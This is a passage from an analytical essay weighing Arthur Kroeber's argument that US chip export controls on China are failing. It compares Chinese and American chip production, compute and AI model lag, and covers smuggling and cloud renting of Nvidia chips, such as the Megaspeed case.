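His Brookings essay suggests the wait could be long. He expected many Chinese technological successes, but wrote that even an economy as large as China's has "no hope" of completely localising the supply chains for high-tech goods. China does not need to make every component itself as long as it can import the rest. But advanced chips have some of the most intricate supply chains, and the controls target the parts China would need to import.

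Kroeber also thinks outside pressure will fail because the United States could never build an alliance to contain China. He told Patel that about 140 countries trade more with China than with America and would refuse to join. This argument is persuasive about trade in general but much less so about chips, where a few countries matter far more than the rest. CSIS's *Balancing the Ledger* describes the Netherlands as having a virtual monopoly on the most critical production equipment. The paper also partly supports Kroeber, because Dutch controls cover only a small number of products and do not single out China, and American allies have not copied the long reach of the US rules.

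Kroeber has since become gloomier about Chinese AI. In a summary dated 30 November 2026 on Gavekal's *Chips* page, he and his colleague Laila Khawaja write that Chinese developers have had to accept that they are "falling farther behind" the American frontier labs. They ask how much tighter US controls will become and how bad things will get for China's labs. They suggest robotics and autonomous driving as a bright spot, because China's manufacturing strength gives it an edge there. The argument about deep infrastructure was more convincing for these products than for the chips used to train language models.

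### Building American capacity instead

Wang and Kroeber want Washington to focus less on weakening China and more on strengthening the United States. They think America still leads in software, biotechnology, AI and university research, but that Trump's cuts to science and hostility to immigration threaten this lead. Their first priority is a larger and better electricity system using nuclear power, gas and renewables, with more storage and high-voltage lines. They would also make permits easier to get, fund more basic research, abolish Trump's tariffs and admit skilled immigrants, since much of the process knowledge American industry needs is now abroad.

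Wang and Kroeber think money alone will not be enough. The Biden administration set aside hundreds of billions of dollars for chips and clean technology, but they say these efforts mostly failed because the United States lacked the infrastructure to support them. A plan to bring internet service to nearly every American had not connected anyone by the time Biden left office. They want Washington to build systems that many industries can use, and to accept some waste in doing so.

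Wang and Kroeber call the controls ineffective but never ask Washington to abolish them. Most of their programme would work just as well with the controls in place, and Wessner recommends combining targeted restrictions with sustained investment in American innovation. To argue for dropping the controls, Wang and Kroeber would need evidence that the controls do more harm than good, for instance by costing American companies sales that would have paid for research, but they do not try to weigh the harm against the benefit.

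Kroeber also proposed to Patel, though not in the essay, that the United States let Chinese companies build factories there. He has in mind electric vehicles, green energy and industrial automation, where American companies could learn from Chinese leaders in those fields as Chinese companies once learned from foreign investors. His example is Tesla, which Beijing allowed in 2018 to build the first wholly foreign-owned car factory in China. Chinese carmakers already had good batteries and software but made cars that few people wanted. Tesla showed them what buyers liked, they hired German designers, and by about 2022 BYD could compete with Tesla on price and quality.

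The careful regulation he has in mind would include rules on where Chinese investors keep their data, like China's rules for foreign companies. He thinks the two governments might agree on terms within one to three years, but he sees large obstacles on both sides. Washington worries about data, and Beijing would be reluctant to let its best companies open plants in America, where their technology might leak to competitors.

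## Has China's progress since 2022 borne him out?

Chinese chip factories have passed the level at which Washington tried to stop them in October 2022, and the best Chinese AI models are only months behind the best public American ones. Both facts support Kroeber's reading. But China still produces a small fraction of the computing power that Nvidia does, and its AI companies have relied heavily on American chips that Washington tried to keep from them.

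### Chipmaking

The most advanced node that Chinese factories run in volume is 7 nanometres, well past the 16/14-nanometre threshold in the 2022 rules. Chris McGuire told ChinaTalk in autumn 2025 that they were making more than 50 million smartphone chips a year. If the rules were meant to hold China at 16/14 nanometres, they failed.

Progress beyond 7 nanometres is harder to find. McGuire thought Huawei's AI chips had probably stalled there. *The Chip War with China Is Failing* (2026), a commentary in Foreign Policy in Focus, sides with Kroeber. But the new Shenzhen factories it attributes to Huawei are also intended to make 7-nanometre chips, so they would increase output at a node China has already reached.

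The obstacle is lithography, the step that prints circuit patterns onto silicon with light. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which China cannot buy. Its factories use the previous type, immersion deep ultraviolet machines, and reach 7 nanometres by printing the same layer several times, which adds cost and defects.

McGuire (2026), in *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, says that China still buys those older machines from the Dutch company ASML. Its 7-nanometre chips therefore show how far it could get with the tools that Washington and its allies left on sale, not that it can do without foreign tools.

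McGuire discusses reports of a Chinese EUV prototype on CSIS's *China's EUV Manhattan Project and Export Control Mythbusting with Chris McGuire*. A reliable Chinese EUV machine would support Kroeber's argument more than any number of 7-nanometre chips, but a prototype is far from being a machine that a factory can run all day. The Foreign Policy in Focus commentary also cites a February 2026 analysis in *American Affairs*, which found that China's toolmaking industry had matured to a degree that seemed implausible a few years ago.

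### McGuire's case that the hardware gap is growing

McGuire argues that what matters is the total computing power a country can produce, which is the quality of its chips multiplied by their quantity. He makes the generous assumption that China's engineers can combine any number of weaker chips without losing performance.

Kroeber judged that Huawei's best chip in 2025, the Ascend 910C, was slightly worse on paper than Nvidia's three-year-old H100, and that Nvidia's best chip was about four times as powerful as the H100. Under its published plans, Huawei would not match the H100 until the end of 2027, five years after Nvidia released it. Nvidia was also making about 5 million AI chips a year, while the Commerce Department thought Huawei could make 200,000 in 2025. A press report implied that Huawei would make 300,000 that year and 600,000 in 2026.

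McGuire then worked out what Huawei would need to draw level in 2027:

1. On the two companies' roadmaps, Nvidia's chip for that year has 26 times the performance of Huawei's.
2. Nvidia might make 7 to 8 million chips, so Huawei would need about 200 million.
3. Suppose that 30% of Huawei's chips come off the production line working, 75% of those survive packaging, and half of China's 7-nanometre capacity goes to AI chips. Huawei would then need 11 million wafers, the silicon discs on which factories make chips. TSMC's output of all kinds is 17 million a year.

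McGuire thinks the real rates are probably lower. He said that with rates of 10%, 50% and 25%, China would need to build another TSMC. That understates his case, because the lower rates multiply the number of wafers by nine, to about 100 million.

The yields are assumptions, not measurements, and McGuire is not a neutral judge, since he worked on technology policy at the National Security Council from 2022 to 2024. Huawei also presented a faster roadmap in September 2026, according to *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026), a study for the research group Epoch AI. But Somala and Bye estimate that Huawei will produce about one twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia. They expect Huawei to improve substantially by 2030 but not to catch up, because the controls limit its most important ways of scaling up.

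Even Huawei's past output may overstate China's manufacturing ability. McGuire said that TSMC had made many of the 910B processors, two of which go into each 910C, and that these had reached China illegally. Huawei also has to get its high-bandwidth memory from within China.

Cheap electricity, which Wang and Kroeber count as a Chinese advantage, has not made up for this so far. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia is one of China's largest, with up to 286 megawatts of power for AI hardware. Cottier and Bye (2026) estimate from satellite images in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* that Horinger has about 7% of the computing power of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee. They expect Horinger to stay far behind until at least 2028.

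The size of the gap depends on what one counts. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, track where AI chips end up, while Rhodium Group forecasts how much compute Chinese companies can use, wherever that compute is located.

| Comparison | American lead | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Best Nvidia chip and best Huawei chip, 2025 | about 4 times | McGuire, in ChinaTalk |
| Planned Nvidia and Huawei chips, 2027 | 26 times | McGuire, in ChinaTalk |
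| Total compute produced by Nvidia and by Huawei | about 25 times | Somala and Bye |
| Compute that has gone to the US and to China since 2022 | about 7 times (72% and 10% of the world total) | Bogaart and colleagues |
| Compute in the US and compute available to Chinese companies, 2027 forecast | 6 to 7 times | Rhodium Group |

Chinese companies are much further behind in the chips their own industry makes than in the chips they can use. Part of the difference is due to Nvidia also supplying the rest of the world. Much of the remainder comes from American chips that Chinese companies have bought, smuggled or rented.

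### The gap between models

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the smallest of the careful estimates of the lag in AI models. Open-weight models are ones anyone can download, and the leading ones are Chinese. Raschka takes an open-weight model's score on an index that combines many tests and finds the first day a public closed model scored as high.

Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 64 days behind the frontier when its weights came out on 4 November 2026. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, only because 29 more days had passed. DeepSeek's R1 was 130 days behind at its release and the earlier Kimi K3 was 95, so the gap at release has been shrinking. By this measure, Wang and Kroeber's 2025 estimate of "at most, six months" has held up well.

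Epoch AI found a larger gap in cybersecurity. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compared scores on security tests alone. The best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched closed models from six to seven months earlier. The figure probably leaves out Moonshot's K3.1 Pro, because Epoch reported it in October, on or before the day Moonshot first offered that model.

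The choice of test matters a great deal. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, noted that on a different index from the one Raschka used, K3.1 Pro ranked second in the world at its release, behind only Claude Opus 5.5. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, warn against measuring every model with one fixed set of benchmarks, because each benchmark reflects when it was designed. They are more impressed by practical use, and say that nobody did economically valuable work with R1, whereas GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks that made Anthropic rich.

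All these figures compare public models. The leading American labs have stronger unreleased models, so the true gap is larger, though nobody outside the labs can say by how much. This may be one reason Kroeber sounded gloomier in November 2026 than you would expect from Raschka's figures.

### How both gaps can exist at once

The AI computing capacity added each quarter has been growing by a factor of about 2.5 a year, according to Bogaart and colleagues. At that rate, a country with a seventh of the American total is roughly two years behind, and one with a twenty-fifth is three and a half years behind. If compute alone determined model quality, Chinese models would trail American ones by years rather than months.

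Efficiency is part of the explanation. A company that follows others can skip experiments that failed elsewhere, and it needs only enough chips for its own models, not as many as the whole American industry. McGuire accepted that Chinese production might support one serious AI company, at least in the Chinese market. Chinese developers also had stocks of American chips from before the rules tightened.

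Chinese companies can also learn from American models through distillation, in which a developer collects a stronger model's answers to many questions and trains its own model on them. This is much cheaper than developing the same abilities from scratch, but someone else must have built the stronger model first. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, counts distillation, smuggled chips and chips rented abroad as the three American sources that kept Chinese companies close to the frontier. Washington and the American labs moved against all three in November 2026.

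Renting may be the largest of these. Chinese companies rent computing capacity abroad equal to about 1 million H100s in 2026, according to *South China Morning Post* figures in ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026). That is more than the number of AI chips Huawei plans to make that year, and most of Huawei's chips are weaker than an H100. A forecast that the rented capacity will reach the equivalent of 2.8 million H100s by the end of 2027 predates the November rule on remote access.

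### Smuggling and weak enforcement

Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, estimates that smuggled and rented chips together make up almost half of China's AI compute. Consistent with this, Rhodium Group forecasts that strict enforcement against smuggling and renting, along with an end to H200 sales, would raise the American lead in 2027 from 6 times to 12 times.

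The best-known case is Megaspeed, a Singapore company that reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth at least $4.6 billion, between 2023 and November 2025. It rented many of them to Alibaba and other Chinese companies. This was generally legal as long as neither the chips' owner nor its parent was headquartered in China. When Nvidia audited Megaspeed in late 2025, it could not find about 50,000 of the chips. Nvidia later said it had located "substantially" all of them, and Megaspeed denies smuggling any.

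Megaspeed's history suggests that avoiding the rules took little ingenuity. A new Singapore entity took ownership of the company in November 2023, three weeks after the Commerce Department tightened the rules on companies headquartered in China. Four days later, Nvidia certified Megaspeed as a cloud partner. McGuire notes that Megaspeed had no customers at the time and finished the year with $5.7 million in cash.

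Nvidia says it cut Megaspeed off in 2025, but Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* that the company imported another $787 million worth of Nvidia chips afterwards. McGuire suspects that some of them came through Aivres, the American affiliate of a Chinese server maker on the Entity List. The controls do not stop anyone from selling AI chips to Chinese firms inside the United States.

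Other cases may be larger. Two people who know Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive, said she had helped arrange shipments of about 240,000 banned Nvidia chips to China, though some of these may be Megaspeed's. In March 2026 prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with smuggling. A Bangkok firm in that case reportedly received $2.5 billion of servers. They would have needed over 100 megawatts of data-centre capacity, and Thailand has only a few hundred.

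Grunewald cites Chinese financing filings according to which Moonshot itself rents banned Nvidia servers inside China. The servers' owner, a drone distributor, got them from an offshoot of a company that sells alcohol online. Moonshot disputes the filings, and they don't show which chips it used to train Kimi K3.1 Pro, the strongest Chinese model. But until this is resolved, the model is poor evidence that China can manage without American hardware.

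Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said in 2025 that there was no evidence of diversion. On 3 December 2026 he told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China. According to Mollman and Feldman's *Jensen Huang hearing* (2026), he said the smuggling happened after Nvidia had sold the chips to computer makers, and that the final users were hard to identify. In his written *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he said he believed Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a customer it thought was diverting them. A Justice Department official said the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia.

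Huang had only recently returned to the job. He stepped down on 12 November. The board reinstated him as president, chief executive and director on 23 November, according to Xinhua's *NVIDIA board reinstates Jensen Huang as president, CEO and board director* (2026).

The hearing did not settle how many chips reached China, which McGuire considers the most important question. The committee's Republican chairman, Tim Scott, said members of both parties were worried about smuggling, intermediaries in third countries and remote access (Hendrix 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

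This makes the small model gap weaker evidence for either side. Chinese companies built their models partly on American chips, so their success does not show that enforced controls would have failed. But supporters cannot assume strict enforcement, since Washington did not achieve it in four years, partly by choice. The Commerce Department reportedly paused its investigation of Megaspeed after Nvidia's general counsel contacted BIS, according to Rhodium Group, and it put the company on the Entity List only after the scandal broke. In *The Nvidia Fiasco Is an Opportunity for Congress*, Scissors and Wong (2026) accuse Washington of "knowingly and aggressively protecting loopholes" that China exploits.

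### Replacing American technology

Beijing's behaviour gives good support to Kroeber's claim that American pressure strengthened China's push for self-sufficiency. Washington had licensed hundreds of thousands of American AI processors for China by May 2026, but Grunewald estimates that only about 40,000 H200s had entered mainland China by November. Rhodium Group describes Beijing as trying to forgo American chips to become self-reliant. *AI Hardware Split as China Targets 9,800 Exaflops by 2030* (Hart, 2026) reports that Chinese buyers avoid American chips even where licences exist, and that DeepSeek plans to install 160,000 Huawei chips in Inner Mongolia. If that plan is real, it would take more than a quarter of the 600,000 AI chips that Huawei reportedly planned for 2026.

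Chinese companies seem less keen than their government on replacing foreign chips with domestic ones. They probably wouldn't rent so much foreign compute, or pay smugglers, if Huawei's chips met their needs. Beijing can keep the H200 out of Chinese data centres, but until November 2026 a developer could still use better chips in Malaysia.

The controls also probably did not speed up China's development of AI chips. In 2019 Huawei designed what was, on paper, the most powerful AI chip in the world, and TSMC made it. McGuire said that after the United States cut Huawei off from TSMC, Huawei made no more AI chips until 2024, and the next one was substantially worse. The sanctions forced Huawei to move production to China, which may eventually help it, but they first set it back several years and it lost its place at the frontier. However, those sanctions predate the countrywide rules.

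### Delay and its limits

Cold War experience suggests that leaky controls can still cause delay. In *Hard Then, Harder Now*, Lind and Mastanduno describe how the Soviet Union evaded CoCom's restrictions through smuggling, espionage and shipments via third countries. In the best-known case, a Japanese and a Norwegian company sold the Soviet Union milling machinery, and it acquired propellers that made its submarines much harder to track.

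Even so, the US official who ran the Defense Department's controls estimated in 1978 that they had contributed to an American lead of two to five years in electronics. The CIA later found that weak enforcement had let the Soviets catch up faster than expected in military uses of integrated circuits. The five-year lag that McGuire gives for Huawei's chips is at the top of the 1978 range.

Lind and Mastanduno doubt that export controls were the main reason the Soviet Union fell behind. The Soviet Union obtained much Western technology, but its economy could not absorb or spread it. China's economy can do both, a point close to Kroeber's argument about its industrial workforce and competing companies. They conclude that controls on China will probably weaken over time.

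They also point out that a country can be dangerous without reaching the frontier. The Soviet Union was behind for decades and still threatened NATO. Similarly, GLM-5.3 may be six months behind in cybersecurity, but in an Epoch AI test it built working attacks on six versions of Firefox for about $1,000 each.

Wessner wrote for CSIS in September 2026 that controls can delay China but not secure lasting American leadership. That fits the Cold War record and the evidence so far on chips. McGuire would dispute that the lead can't last. He expects China's chip shortage to get worse in 2028 and 2029, because demand for compute is growing faster than Chinese factories can expand, unless China learns to make its own chipmaking tools on a large scale. Rhodium's forecasts for 2030 are consistent with both views. With strict enforcement, the American lead in compute could be 17 times if Chinese chip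 production grows slowly, or 5 times if it grows quickly.
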